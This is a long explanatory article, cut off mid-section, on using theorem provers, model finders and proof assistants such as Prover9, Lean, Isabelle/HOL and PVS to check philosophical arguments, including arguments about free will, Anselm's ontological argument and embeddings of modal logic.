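# Computational formalizations of philosophical reasoning and how far they have gone

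## What it means to put a philosophical argument on a computer

Computational philosophy is the use of computer programs to state, check and explore philosophical reasoning. Logicians and computer scientists built much of its software for other purposes, such as proving mathematical theorems and verifying computer chips. Since the 2000s philosophers have applied the same programs to arguments about God, possible worlds and morality. Stanford University's *Computational Metaphysics* describes how the philosopher Edward Zalta's group uses them to derive metaphysical claims from formal axioms. The computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller leads a group at FU Berlin that uses them to look for errors in published philosophical arguments.

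Both groups take their motto from Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), who hoped that two philosophers in a dispute could one day pick up their pens and say "Let us calculate!" He planned a *characteristica universalis*, a written language with simple signs for simple concepts and compound signs for compound ones, and a *calculus ratiocinator*, a set of rules for transforming strings of those signs. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat 2012), an English translation of a French study from 1901, collects the passages in which Leibniz explained what he expected from this plan. He thought a fallacy would show up on the page as a mistake in calculation, as glaring as a grammatical error, and that reasoning would leave "visible traces on paper" for anyone to examine at leisure. He also expected the language to contain an encyclopedia, so that whoever learned the signs would learn the true definitions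 of things.

Without that last hope, calculation settles less than the motto suggests. As Couturat points out, every deduction is relative to its premises, including definitions. People who grant the premises must accept the consequences, but two philosophers who start from different premises can both calculate correctly and still disagree.

Modern logic supplied the calculus. George Boole gave logic an algebra in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1879 Gottlob Frege published the *Begriffsschrift*, a formula language he presented as a first step towards Leibniz's general characteristic. Historians still dispute whether Leibniz influenced these logicians or merely anticipated them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Influence on 19th Century Logic*. The logician Ernst Schröder complained at the time that Frege had produced only a calculus, not the promised language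 of concepts. His complaint still partly applies to philosophy, because nobody has compiled the dictionary of simple concepts, and a philosopher who wants to calculate has to decide what the letters in the formulas stand for.

### An argument about free acts

Here is an argument of a familiar kind. Either earlier events determine an act, or the act is random. An act is unfree if earlier events determine it, and it is also unfree if it is random. So every act is unfree.

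Write D(x) for "earlier events determine x", R(x) for "x is random" and U(x) for "x is unfree", and let x range over acts. With ∀x for "for every act x", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the argument becomes:

1. ∀x (D(x) ∨ R(x))
2. ∀x (D(x) → U(x))
3. ∀x (R(x) → U(x))
4. Therefore ∀x U(x)

Logicians call an argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument about acts is also valid, but whether it is sound is a question about the world and about freedom. Compatibilists, who hold that an act can be both determined and free, reject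 premise 2.

A **theorem prover** is a program that searches for a proof of a formula from given premises. The user enters the three premises and the conclusion. Many provers then add the denial of the conclusion to the premises and look for a contradiction. Suppose some act a is not unfree, written ¬U(a). By premise 2, earlier events do not determine a. By premise 1, then, a is random, and by premise 3 it is unfree, which contradicts the supposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) works through a refutation of the same form. The refutation takes eight lines, counting the premises and the denied conclusion, if each step builds on the one before. A naive program that combines everything with everything needs 21 lines and derives the same formula six times. Most of the skill in writing provers goes into avoiding such waste. The run ends when the program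 finds a proof, establishes that there is none, or runs out of time or memory.

A **model finder** searches for a small structure in which given formulas are true. If we delete premise 3 and ask for a case in which the remaining premises hold and the conclusion fails, the program returns a world with a single act that is random, undetermined and free. This world is a countermodel, which shows that the conclusion does not follow from premises 1 and 2 alone. The program can also show that premises are consistent by finding a structure that satisfies all of them. This check is worth running first, because every conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

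The model finder also helps with an ambiguity in the word "random" that the formulas above conceal. Premise 1 is safe only if "random" covers every act that earlier events leave undetermined, but premise 3 is plausible only if it means something narrower, such as "happens by chance, outside the agent's control". If we use different letters for the two senses, N(x) for "undetermined" in premise 1 and C(x) for "a matter of chance" in premise 3, the argument becomes invalid. The countermodel has one act that is undetermined, not a matter of chance, and free, and some defenders of free will believe such acts exist. Neither program could have detected the ambiguity, because the formulas used R for both senses, so a person had to suspect it from the English.

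In a **proof assistant**, a person or another program writes the proof and a small trusted core checks it. In Lean, one of the two proof assistants that matter most for philosophy (the other is Isabelle/HOL), the whole argument fits in a few lines:

```lean
theorem all_unfree (Act : Type) (D R U : Act → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ x, D x ∨ R x)
    (h2 : ∀ x, D x → U x)
    (h3 : ∀ x, R x → U x) : ∀ x, U x :=
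  fun x => (h1 x).elim (h2 x) (h3 x)
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, with the premises labelled h1 to h3. The last line is the proof, which takes any act x, splits premise 1 into its two cases, and applies premise 2 to one and premise 3 to the other. Deleting h3 from the statement causes an error where the proof uses it.

### What the user has to trust

A prover is a large program that uses many search techniques, and an error in one of them could produce an invalid proof. A countermodel carries less risk because a reader can usually check a small one by hand. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a paper on verifying cryptographic software in Lean, explains how proof assistants guard against such errors. A small, carefully written piece of code called the kernel rechecks each step against the rules of the logic and rejects invalid proofs, so faults in the automation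 that helps a user construct a proof do no harm.

Besides the kernel, a reader has to trust two things, one of which is the axioms. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends checking that the list contains none beyond three standard ones. Lean treats a gap in a proof as an extra axiom, so an unfinished proof shows up in the list too. The theorem about acts depends on no axioms because its premises are part of its statement. If a philosopher declared the premises as axioms instead, they would be listed by name.

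The other is the translation. The Lean manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the checks it describes mostly address the first. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* warns that if somebody defines multiplication wrongly, a flawless proof about "multiplication" will be about something else. The same division holds when an AI system writes the proof. In *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), an AI system wrote all the Lean under a mathematician's direction, and the mathematician remained responsible for ensuring that the statement was faithful.

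Kernels do occasionally fail. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs that let a specially constructed program get any statement accepted. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Ramana Kumar exposed the second by publishing an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a statement about whole numbers, which Lean accepted. The developers published a fix an hour after the bug was reported, according to their account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independent checker also missed the error, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, so it is worth rechecking important proofs with more than one program. Still, an honest formalization of an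 argument about free will is very unlikely to trigger such a bug and quite likely to mistranslate part of the argument.

### Properties and possible worlds

The formulas about acts belong to first-order logic, in which "for every" and "there is" range over individuals only. Philosophers often want more. Take the claim that two acts alike in all their physical properties are also alike in freedom. To write "all their physical properties" directly, one needs a quantifier over properties:

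∀x ∀y ( ∀P (Phys(P) → (P(x) ↔ P(y))) → (U(x) ↔ U(y)) )

Here Phys is a property of properties, and ↔ means "if and only if". A logic that allows this is a higher-order logic (HOL). Some versions of the ontological argument, which reasons from a concept of God to God's existence, need HOL because they refer to a being with every positive property. The added expressive power makes it harder to search for proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on automated reasoning also notes that higher-order logic is incomplete, so any prover will be unable to prove some valid formulas.

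Philosophers also often reason about what must be so and what might have been. Modal logic adds two symbols, □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". On the usual interpretation, □p is true at a possible world if p is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇p is true if p is true at at least one such world. "Accessible from" means roughly "possible relative to", and different conditions on accessibility give different modal logics. For instance, if every world is accessible from itself, then whatever is necessary is true.

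Formal notation can reveal a gap in an argument, as it does with an old argument for fatalism. Necessarily, if God knows that Anna will lie, Anna will lie. God does know it. So Anna will lie necessarily. In symbols, the premises are □(K → A) and K, and the conclusion is □A. A countermodel with two worlds shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. In the actual world K and A are both true, and in the other, which is accessible from it, both are false. The conditional holds in both worlds, but A is false in the second, so □A is false in the actual world. The conclusion does follow if the second premise is changed to □K, the claim that God's knowledge is itself necessary. A fatalist therefore has to defend □K, which is easy to overlook in the English version because the scope of "necessarily" is unclear.

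### What no program can decide

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*, which was to find a mechanical procedure that determines whether any given first-order formula is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its letters. An argument with finitely many premises is valid exactly when the formula "if the premises, then the conclusion" is valid, so a solution would have achieved Leibniz's goal of settling arguments by calculation, for every argument that first-order logic can express. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no such procedure exists. Higher-order logic contains first-order logic, so no such procedure exists for it either.

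Half of what Hilbert wanted exists. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a computer can generate all such strings in order and check whether each one proves a given formula. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that this method, though extremely slow, eventually finds a proof of every valid first-order formula. If the formula is invalid, the program may run forever, and while it runs the user can't tell whether it is about to succeed.

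Running a model finder alongside the prover does not settle every case, because some countermodels are infinite. Suppose that every event has an earlier event as its cause, that "earlier than" is transitive, and that no event is earlier than itself. These premises are consistent, since the integers in their usual order satisfy them, but no finite structure does. A program that tries structures with one event, then two, then three will never find a model, though a person can quickly think of one.

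The theorem is less damaging to a calculating philosophy than it sounds. Computers can still check proofs, and there are decision procedures for restricted kinds of formula, several of which were known before 1936. The argument about acts belongs to one of these kinds because each of its predicates applies to one thing at a time. Three predicates allow only eight kinds of act, and the truth of such formulas depends only on which of the eight occur. A program can check all 255 possibilities and determine whether the argument is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing himself thought that many smaller decision problems, often solvable, had replaced the one great unsolvable problem. Even a positive answer to Hilbert would not have settled the dispute between compatibilists and their opponents, because they disagree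 about premise 2.

### Four tasks, and reasoning that is open to inspection

The work on the argument about acts involved four separate tasks, and computers are not equally good at them:

1. Checking an inference, that is, confirming that each step of a given proof follows. A kernel does this mechanically.
2. Searching for proofs or countermodels. Programs do this too, often better than people, but with no general guarantee of an answer.
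3. Turning prose into formulas. This is where the two senses of "random" had to come apart, and none of the programs described so far contributes to it.
4. Judging premises. A prover takes premises as given. Other methods do bear on them, among them reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles until they fit, and the use of credences, which are degrees of belief represented by probabilities.

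A philosopher can gain a good deal from a computer without fully automating any of these tasks. Reasoning is open to inspection when its premises are listed, anyone can recheck each step, and people can see the effect of changing a premise. The Lean file about acts meets this standard, although a person wrote every line of it. A reader who thinks that only some random acts are unfree can weaken h3 accordingly, rerun the file and see the proof fail. A program that printed only "valid" would automate the search without letting readers inspect the reasoning.

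A proof can also be open to inspection without being easy to read. The Stanford Encyclopedia estimates that proofs of research problems can run to hundreds of thousands of steps, and nobody checks those by eye. Anyone can recheck such a proof, but only by running a checker on it. A person can and should read the short part at the top, which contains the definitions, the premises and the conclusion.

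## First-order theorem provers and Anselm's argument

Early work in computational metaphysics relied on theorem provers for first-order logic, which lacks both quantifiers over properties and modal symbols. Metaphysicians often talk about properties and possible worlds, so their claims had to be translated into first-order logic. Branden Fitelson and Edward Zalta published a way to do this in 2007. They entered a fragment of object theory, Zalta's axiomatic theory of abstract objects, into a first-order prover called Prover9.

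Fitelson and Zalta's method treats everything as an individual and labels its kind. Properties, propositions, possible worlds and ordinary objects all belong to one domain, and labels such as Object, Relation1 (for properties) and Proposition distinguish them. "x has the property F", normally written F(x), becomes Ex1(F,x), a relation between two individuals, so a quantifier over properties becomes an ordinary first-order quantifier. "Necessarily p" becomes "p is true at every point". Points serve as possible worlds, but Fitelson and Zalta avoided the word "world" because object theory has its own definition of worlds, and they wanted to prove theorems about those.

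Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, illustrate the recoding with the principle that whatever is necessary is true. In logical notation it is short:

∀p (□p → p)

Prover9 reads it like this:

```
all x (Proposition(x) -> (all y (Point(y) -> True(x,y)) -> True(x,W))).
```

W is the point that stands for the actual world. Any proposition that is true at every point is true at W.

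Prover9 also proved in this language that every possible world is maximal. Zalta (2024), in *Seminar on Axiomatic Metaphysics*, defines a possible world as a situation that might have made true all and only the truths. A situation is maximal if, for every proposition, it makes true either that proposition or its negation. As with the argument about free acts, the proof is a refutation. Suppose some world w makes neither p nor its negation true. By the definition of a world, there is a point d such that w makes true exactly the propositions true at d. Either p or its negation is true at d, so w makes one of them true, which contradicts the supposition.

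Zalta had already proved this on paper. According to Kirchner and colleagues, however, during the project Fitelson and Zalta discovered an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that Zalta and a co-author had left to readers as an exercise.

### Anselm's argument in symbols

Prover9's best-known philosophical result concerns an argument that Anselm of Canterbury gave around 1078 in the second chapter of his *Proslogion*. Anselm wrote that even a fool who denies God understands the words "something than which nothing greater can be conceived", so such a thing exists at least in the fool's understanding. If it existed only there, one could conceive of it as also existing in reality, which is greater. One could then conceive of something greater than the thing than which nothing greater can be conceived, which is absurd. Anselm concluded that it exists in reality too.

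In *On the Logic of the Ontological Argument*, Oppenheimer and Zalta (1991) read Anselm's argument without using possibility or necessity, though many philosophers have read it as an argument about both. Their reading depends on the difference between "there is such a thing as x", for which they use the quantifier ∃, and "x exists in reality", for which they use a predicate, E!(x). They can therefore say without contradiction that there are things that do not exist, but a reader who finds that claim unintelligible will not accept their reading.

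Let C(x) mean "x can be conceived" and G(x,y) "x is greater than y". Then let φ(x) abbreviate "x can be conceived, and nothing greater than x can be conceived":

φ(x) = C(x) ∧ ¬∃y (G(y,x) ∧ C(y))

Logicians write "the x such that φ(x)" as ιxφ and call it a definite description. The argument has three non-logical premises:

- Premise 1: ∃x φ(x)
- Premise 2: ¬E!(ιxφ) → ∃y (G(y,ιxφ) ∧ C(y))
- Connectedness: ∀x ∀y (G(x,y) ∨ G(y,x) ∨ x = y)

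Premise 2 is Anselm's claim that if the greatest conceivable thing did not exist, one could conceive of something greater. Connectedness ensures that at most one thing satisfies φ, because if two different things did, one would be greater than the other, and the other would then fail to satisfy φ. By Premise 1, at least one thing satisfies φ, so exactly one does, and the description refers to it. Since this thing satisfies φ, one can conceive of nothing greater. If it did not exist, then by Premise 2 one could conceive of something greater, so it exists. Oppenheimer and Zalta then define God as ιxφ.

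They were surprised that "greater than" need not be transitive, or an ordering of any kind. Connectedness is still a strong assumption. Blumson (2026), in *Anselm's God in Isabelle/HOL*, objects that two people may be equally great without being the same person. The proof also works for perfections other than existence. With "is omnipotent" in place of E!, the same steps show that God is omnipotent, provided that if a greatest thing lacked omnipotence, one could conceive of something greater.

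### One premise or three

Oppenheimer and Zalta later ran the argument through Prover9 and found that the program did not use all the premises. *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reported that God's existence follows from Premise 2 alone.

The shorter proof relies on a feature of their logic. A simple sentence about "the F" is false if there is no F, or more than one. It follows that if something is greater than the F, there is such a thing as the F. The proof then goes:

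1. Suppose ¬E!(ιxφ).
2. By Premise 2, ∃y (G(y,ιxφ) ∧ C(y)).
3. Call one such thing h, so that G(h,ιxφ).
4. Line 3 is a true simple sentence about ιxφ, so there is such a thing: ∃y (y = ιxφ).
5. That thing satisfies its own description, so ¬∃y (G(y,ιxφ) ∧ C(y)).
6. Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other, so E!(ιxφ).

Premise 2 evidently assumes more than it seems to. Anyone who thinks there is no greatest conceivable thing, just as there is no largest number, must reject it, although it sounds like a harmless conditional in English. For them, the if-clause is true but the then-clause is false, because there is no such thing for anything to be greater than.

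In 2012 the philosopher Paweł Garbacz objected that Prover9's shortcut was a product of the coding. Prover9 has no symbol for "the x such that", so Oppenheimer and Zalta had written Is_the(x,F) for "x is the F". *The Clausifications of the Premises*, a companion page to their paper, lists what the program received, including this definition of God:

```
Is_the(g,none_greater).
```

A first-order prover assumes that every name refers to something. In *The Ontological Argument in PVS*, Rushby (2013) summarizes the objection that introducing the name without first checking that the description refers amounts to asserting that it does. With the line introducing g in place, if g did not exist, Premise 2 would imply that something conceivable is greater than g, which the definition of none_greater rules out. Without that line, Premise 2 proves nothing by itself, because in this coding it is about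 whatever object is the greatest conceivable thing and is true by default if there is none. The line was labelled as a definition, but it assumed what Premise 1 and connectedness were meant to prove, that the description refers.

Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017), in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*, conceded most of this. They listed four mistakes in the old coding, some of which Garbacz had noticed, and wrote a new coding that has no name for God. With the new coding, Prover9 needs all three premises. They had worked out the short proof above after studying the program's output. They still defend it as valid and interesting, but acknowledge that Prover9 found a different proof.

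Their correction does not resolve a difference between Premise 2 in the new coding and Premise 2 in the short proof. If there is no greatest conceivable thing, the coded premise is true and the short proof's premise is false. So whether Anselm needs one premise or three depends on how one reads a sentence about "the greatest" when there may be no such thing, and a prover cannot determine which reading to use. Blumson found the same issue in Isabelle/HOL. Its model finder, Nitpick, produced a countermodel to the one-premise argument until he explicitly assumed that "greater than" is a simple, or atomic, predicate. The Prover9 coding had implicitly treated every predicate as atomic.

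### Types, and a test for begging the question

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, rebuilt the argument in PVS, a system for verifying software and hardware designs. PVS assigns types to expressions, and a type can include a condition. In Rushby's version, "the" is a function that accepts only sets with exactly one member, so anyone who writes "the greatest" must prove that the set of greatest beings has exactly one member. The proof uses Premise 1 and connectedness. Nobody can skip them by introducing a name, so the mistake in the Prover9 coding could not have gone unnoticed in this version.

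Rushby also checked that his premises were consistent by giving a model in which the beings are the natural numbers, "greater" means "smaller", and to exist in reality is to be less than 4. The greatest being in this model is zero, so the premises do not require a theological reading.

He then turned to an old complaint, that the argument begs the question by assuming what it sets out to prove. Rushby (2020), in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, proposes a formal test. Call the conclusion C, the suspect premise Q and the other premises P. Q strictly begs the question if C and Q are equivalent given P:

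P ⊢ C ↔ Q

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In a valid argument, P and Q already prove C, so the test is only whether P and C prove Q.

Premise 2 fails the test. Rushby states it more generally, as the claim that for every being that does not exist in reality there is a greater one. This follows from the conclusion that the greatest being exists. If a being x does not exist, then x is not the greatest being. By connectedness, one of the two is greater than the other. Nothing is greater than the greatest being, so the greatest being must be greater than x. Rushby credits Garbacz with noticing this circularity first.

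The philosophers Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter read Anselm's phrase as "something than which nothing is greater" rather than "that than which nothing is greater", which makes connectedness unnecessary. Without connectedness, Premise 2 no longer follows from the conclusion, since it might be that no being is greater than any other. Rushby calls a premise weakly question-begging if adding a plausible assumption makes the argument circular again. Here it is enough to add that a greatest being is greater than every other being.

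Rushby's third criterion, indirect begging, covers a premise that exactly fills the gap left in a proof once all the routine steps are done. One such premise is the claim that whatever exists in reality is greater than whatever does not. He used this claim in 2013 in place of Premise 2, believing that it avoided the circularity.

The strict test is an unreliable way to detect question-begging. Suppose a detective argues that either the butler or the gardener did it, and the gardener didn't, so the butler did. Given that the gardener is innocent, the first premise is equivalent to the conclusion, so the argument fails the test. Rushby accepts this result for arguments of that form because he thinks one should judge a premise after taking in the others. But the detective may have known that only two people had keys long before she suspected the butler. An argument is circular if people have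 no reason to believe the premise unless they already believe the conclusion, and a relation between formulas doesn't show what reasons anyone has.

Adding an irrelevant claim to a premise can also make it pass the test. If Q fails, "Q, and snow is white" will usually pass, because the conclusion entails nothing about snow. The premises that fail are therefore those that claim no more than the argument needs, which is ordinarily a virtue. Oppenheimer and Zalta made a related objection in their reply to critics, *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II* (2022). In an addendum, Rushby accepts that his definitions do not discriminate well enough and says that human judgment has to decide each case.

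He is more persuasive when he rewrites the premise. "If a being does not exist in reality, there is a greater one" is equivalent to "if there is none greater than a being, it exists in reality", or whatever is greatest exists. A doubter who accepted the first wording will probably hesitate at the second. A defender can reply that Premise 2 has independent support, and Blumson checked one such defence, by the philosopher Ted Parent. Parent derives Premise 2 from several further claims, including that if God is one of two things and only one of the two exists, God is the one that exists. The derivation also requires "exists in the understanding" to be an atomic predicate, which would mean that if the largest positive integer exists in the understanding, there is a largest positive integer. Parent himself doubts this requirement, and it is a much more specific point to dispute than whether the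 whole argument is circular.

Rushby thinks a second defect is worse. Once Premise 2 becomes "whatever is greatest exists", the proof no longer uses the meaning of "greatest", so one could substitute "the most perfect island", as Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo did to mock the argument. This criticism seems too harsh, because every valid argument stays valid when its terms are replaced. What matters is whether the premises stay true, and Rushby had pointed out in 2013 that there is no most perfect island, because one can always add another palm tree.

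### What the first-order versions leave out

None of these first-order versions contains Anselm's comparison between a being that is only in the understanding and that same being existing in reality as well. Stating the comparison requires describing two beings that share all their relevant properties except existence in reality, and that takes a quantifier over properties. Prover9 can imitate such a quantifier, but the user has to supply properties by hand. For example, Oppenheimer and Zalta had to define none_greater and then declare it to be a property on a separate line. The rule for "the x such that φ" has a similar problem. It is a schema with one instance for each formula φ, and first-order logic cannot state it as a single axiom about formulas.

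Necessity is harder to express in first-order provers. In the third chapter of the *Proslogion*, Anselm argues about what cannot fail to exist, and logicians usually formalize that argument in modal logic. Rushby (2022), in *Mechanized Analysis of Anselm's Modal Ontological Argument*, used PVS to compare several published versions and found them essentially similar, and trivial once one takes the modal axioms into account. To express such an argument in Prover9, a user would have to replace each "necessarily" with a quantifier over points, as in the formula at the start of this section. Kirchner and colleagues report that as philosophical claims became more expressive, their first-order versions became more complex and the resulting proofs harder to understand. Prover9 was easy to use and could find proofs unaided, but Zalta's group moved to Isabelle/HOL, where a user can define □ once and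 then use it throughout.

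## How modal logic is translated into higher-order logic

Isabelle/HOL has no built-in symbol for necessity, so users have to define one. Most computational metaphysicians use definitions that go back to *Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory* (Benzmüller and Paulson, 2009). These definitions form a **shallow embedding**, a translation that defines the operators of one logic as terms of a host logic. Isabelle's provers and its model finder, Nitpick, can then work on modal arguments without being modified.

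### Propositions as functions from worlds

The translation takes the possible-worlds reading of □ and ◇ literally. It adds a type for worlds to the types for individuals and truth values, and treats a proposition as a function from worlds to truth values. For example, the proposition that it is raining returns "true" for worlds where it is raining and "false" for all others. A property is a function from individuals to propositions.

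HOL names functions with the symbol λ, so that "λw. …" stands for the function that takes w to whatever follows the dot. Write r w v for "v is accessible from w", and φ v for "φ is true at v". The definitions are then:

```
¬φ       =   λw. ¬(φ w)
φ ∧ ψ    =   λw. φ w ∧ ψ w
φ → ψ    =   λw. φ w → ψ w
□φ       =   λw. ∀v (r w v → φ v)
◇φ       =   λw. ∃v (r w v ∧ φ v)
```

The symbols on the left belong to modal logic and those on the right to HOL. The first three lines apply HOL's connectives at each world separately, which logicians call lifting. Only the definitions of □ and ◇ refer to other worlds. A formula is valid if it is true at every world, so the translation defines ⌊φ⌋, "φ is valid", as ∀w. φ w.

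In the fatalist's argument about Anna's lie, the premises □(K → A) and K, taken as true at a world w, expand to ∀v (r w v → (K v → A v)) and K w. The conclusion □A expands to ∀v (r w v → A v). This does not follow, because deriving it would require K v for every v accessible from w, and the second premise is only that K holds at w. Isabelle carries out such expansions automatically.

The alternative to a shallow embedding is a deep embedding, which represents each modal formula as data and defines a separate function to compute its truth value. Logicians need this to prove theorems about formulas, such as theorems about substituting one formula into another. In *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, Benzmüller (2025) tried both kinds on 38 valid statements of propositional modal logic. Isabelle's automation found proofs of 36 with the leanest shallow embedding and 33 with the deep one. The problems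 were simple and the gap is small, but formulas expand to shorter HOL terms in the lean version, which gives provers less to process.

### Everything, or everything that exists

Quantifiers can be lifted in two ways, and the difference matters in metaphysics. A possibilist quantifier ranges over all individuals, whether or not they exist at the world in question. An actualist quantifier ranges over those that exist there, and its definition uses a predicate E x w, "x exists at w":

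```
∀x φ(x)    =   λw. ∀x (φ x w)
∀ᴱx φ(x)   =   λw. ∀x (E x w → φ x w)
```

The Barcan formula, named after the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, separates them. If everything is necessarily P, according to the formula, then necessarily everything is P:

∀x □P(x) → □∀x P(x)

The Barcan formula says that if everything is necessarily P, then necessarily everything is P. With possibilist quantifiers, both sides expand to the claim that every individual is P at every accessible world, so the formula is valid. Benzmüller and Paulson's provers confirmed it and its converse in under a second. With actualist quantifiers, the formula fails. Suppose that everything that exists is physical and could not have been otherwise, but that there could have been a ghost. Then everything is necessarily physical, but at some accessible world something is not physical. The English word "everything" can mean either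 quantifier, so the person formalizing an argument has to choose one, and the choice is visible in the file.

The possibilist quantifier can also range over propositions and properties. In ∀φ (□φ → φ), for instance, φ ranges over functions from worlds to truth values.

### Conditions on accessibility

So far nothing restricts r, and the resulting logic is called K. A user gets a stronger logic by adding conditions on r as axioms, each of which makes a further schema valid:

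| Logic | Condition on r | Schemas it adds to K |
|---|---|---|
| K | none | none |
| KB | symmetric: if r w v, then r v w | φ → □◇φ |
| S4 | reflexive: r w w; and transitive: if r w v and r v u, then r w u | □φ → φ and □φ → □□φ |
| S5 | reflexive, symmetric and transitive | all three |

S5 allows a simpler definition, which Kirchner and colleagues use in a worked example. They drop the accessibility relation r and define □φ as λw. ∀v (φ v), so □φ holds when φ is true at every world.

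Nitpick helps show which conditions a claim needs. Benzmüller used it to test whether reflexivity alone yields □φ → □□φ, and it returned a countermodel with three worlds, a, b and c. Each world is accessible from itself, b is accessible from a, and c is accessible from b but not from a. If φ is true only at a and b, then □φ is true at a but false at b, because c is accessible from b. Since b is accessible from a, □□φ is false at a.

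In *Systematic Verification of the Modal Logic Cube in Isabelle/HOL*, Benzmüller, Claus and Sultana (2015) applied this procedure to a standard map of modal logics. To show that KB proves more than K, they entered the false conjecture that every relation is symmetric. Nitpick found a counterexample with two worlds. They then used Isabelle to prove that any two-world model allows a non-symmetric relation, and also proved that one world is not enough for a counterexample.

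### Deriving reflexivity from a modal schema

The table pairs the schema □φ → φ with reflexivity. It is easy to see that the schema holds if r is reflexive. The converse shows what quantifying over propositions can do. Suppose the schema is valid for every φ. Written out in HOL, this is

∀w ∀φ ( ∀v (r w v → φ v) → φ w )

The derivation then goes:

1. Take any world w.
2. Substitute λu. (r w u) for φ. Now φ v becomes r w v, and φ w becomes r w w.
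3. The formula becomes ∀v (r w v → r w v) → r w w.
4. The if-clause is trivially true, so r w w.
5. Since w was any world, r is reflexive.

Benzmüller and colleagues found that Isabelle proves the whole equivalence with a one-line command. The equivalences for symmetry and transitivity need little more. Only step 2 takes ingenuity, because the schema doesn't indicate which proposition to substitute. Provers still have difficulty with this kind of choice. In Benzmüller's 2025 experiments, they could not derive transitivity from Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, apparently because they could not find the right term.

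### When a translation is faithful

With a bad translation, HOL could prove modal formulas that are not valid, or fail to prove some that are. The translation is **sound** if φ is valid in the modal logic whenever ⌊φ⌋ is valid in HOL, and **complete** if the converse holds. A translation with both properties is **faithful**.

Validity means truth in all models, so whether the translation is faithful depends on which models of HOL are counted. In a standard model, a quantifier over propositions ranges over every set of worlds. HOL is incomplete if validity means truth in all standard models. Leon Henkin therefore also allowed models in which the quantifier may range over a smaller collection, provided that every term of HOL still denotes something in the model. Fewer formulas are valid under this broader definition, but it has sound and complete proof systems.

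Benzmüller and Paulson proved on paper that their translation is sound and complete with respect to Henkin models. They converted modal models into Henkin models and back, and checked for each connective that the conversion preserves truth at a world. Some of this work can now be automated in Isabelle. In 2025 Benzmüller defined both a deep and a shallow embedding of propositional modal logic, and Isabelle proved by a short automatic induction that they agree. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) does the same for modal logic with possibilist quantifiers over individuals. Varying domains, where different things exist at different worlds, remain future work, and neither result covers quantifiers over properties.

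### One host for many logics

Replacing the definition of □ is enough to change the logic. A user who wants to reason about both knowledge and obligation can define two boxes, each with its own accessibility relation. Conditionals such as "if it had rained, the match would have been cancelled" need slightly more. Benzmüller, in *Higher-Order Automated Theorem Provers*, embeds a logic for them that has a selection function f, which picks out the worlds relevant to an if-clause at a given world:

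φ ⇒ ψ   =   λw. ∀v (f w φ v → ψ v)

The same provers then work on conditionals, which saves a great deal of programming. Benzmüller (2009), in *Automating Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory*, pointed out that logicians had published a vast number of proof systems for particular modal logics but had implemented very few of them. Using the same provers also lets two philosophers who disagree about the right logic run the same argument under both logics and compare the results.

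The method has limits. Some logics have only infinite models, so Nitpick cannot find models for them, and Zalta's object theory needs an extra layer on top of the embedding. A subtler problem affects every logic that quantifies over propositions or properties, and it already arises in the derivation of reflexivity.

### Terms that modal logic cannot express

Step 2 substituted λu. (r w u), the proposition true at exactly the worlds accessible from w. No formula of ordinary modal logic has this meaning, because a modal formula describes the world where it is evaluated and whatever is accessible from there, and contains no name for a particular world w. Hybrid logics add such names, called nominals. A nominal is a proposition true at exactly one world, and in HOL the nominal for w is λu. (u = w).

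Nominals make some proofs very short. To derive symmetry from φ → □◇φ, let v be accessible from w and replace φ with the nominal that is true only at w. Because the nominal is true at w, it must be possible at v, so w is accessible from v.

In these examples the substitution does no harm, because reflexivity and symmetry are already claims about worlds. But suppose that the premises and conclusion are modal formulas, that one premise begins "for every property", and that a prover applies it to the property of being at a successor of w. The proof is correct in HOL, but a philosopher who accepted the premise only for properties that the modal language can express has not accepted that instance. To see that the proof used it, a reader has to inspect the proof itself as well as the definitions, premises and conclusion at the top of the file.

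Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, traces the problem to a decision he and Paulson made in 2009. An early version of the embedding excluded terms that depend on particular worlds, and they dropped this restriction because neither soundness nor completeness required it. For modal logics that quantify only over individuals, the embedding remains complete for the modal language.

### An audit of 427 facts

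To find out whether a theorem belongs to the modal logic, Benzmüller wrote a program that examines its existing proof, which avoids the work of proving it again in a proof system for that logic. Proof assistants can store a proof term, a complete record of a proof's steps, including every substitution. The program finds each term that the proof substitutes for a variable over propositions, properties or sets of properties, expands the definitions in it, and checks it against a grammar of the modal language. It flags any term outside the grammar, such as an equation between worlds or a mention of r. It allows ordinary reasoning about worlds, such as "let v be accessible from w", because this only spells out what □ means.

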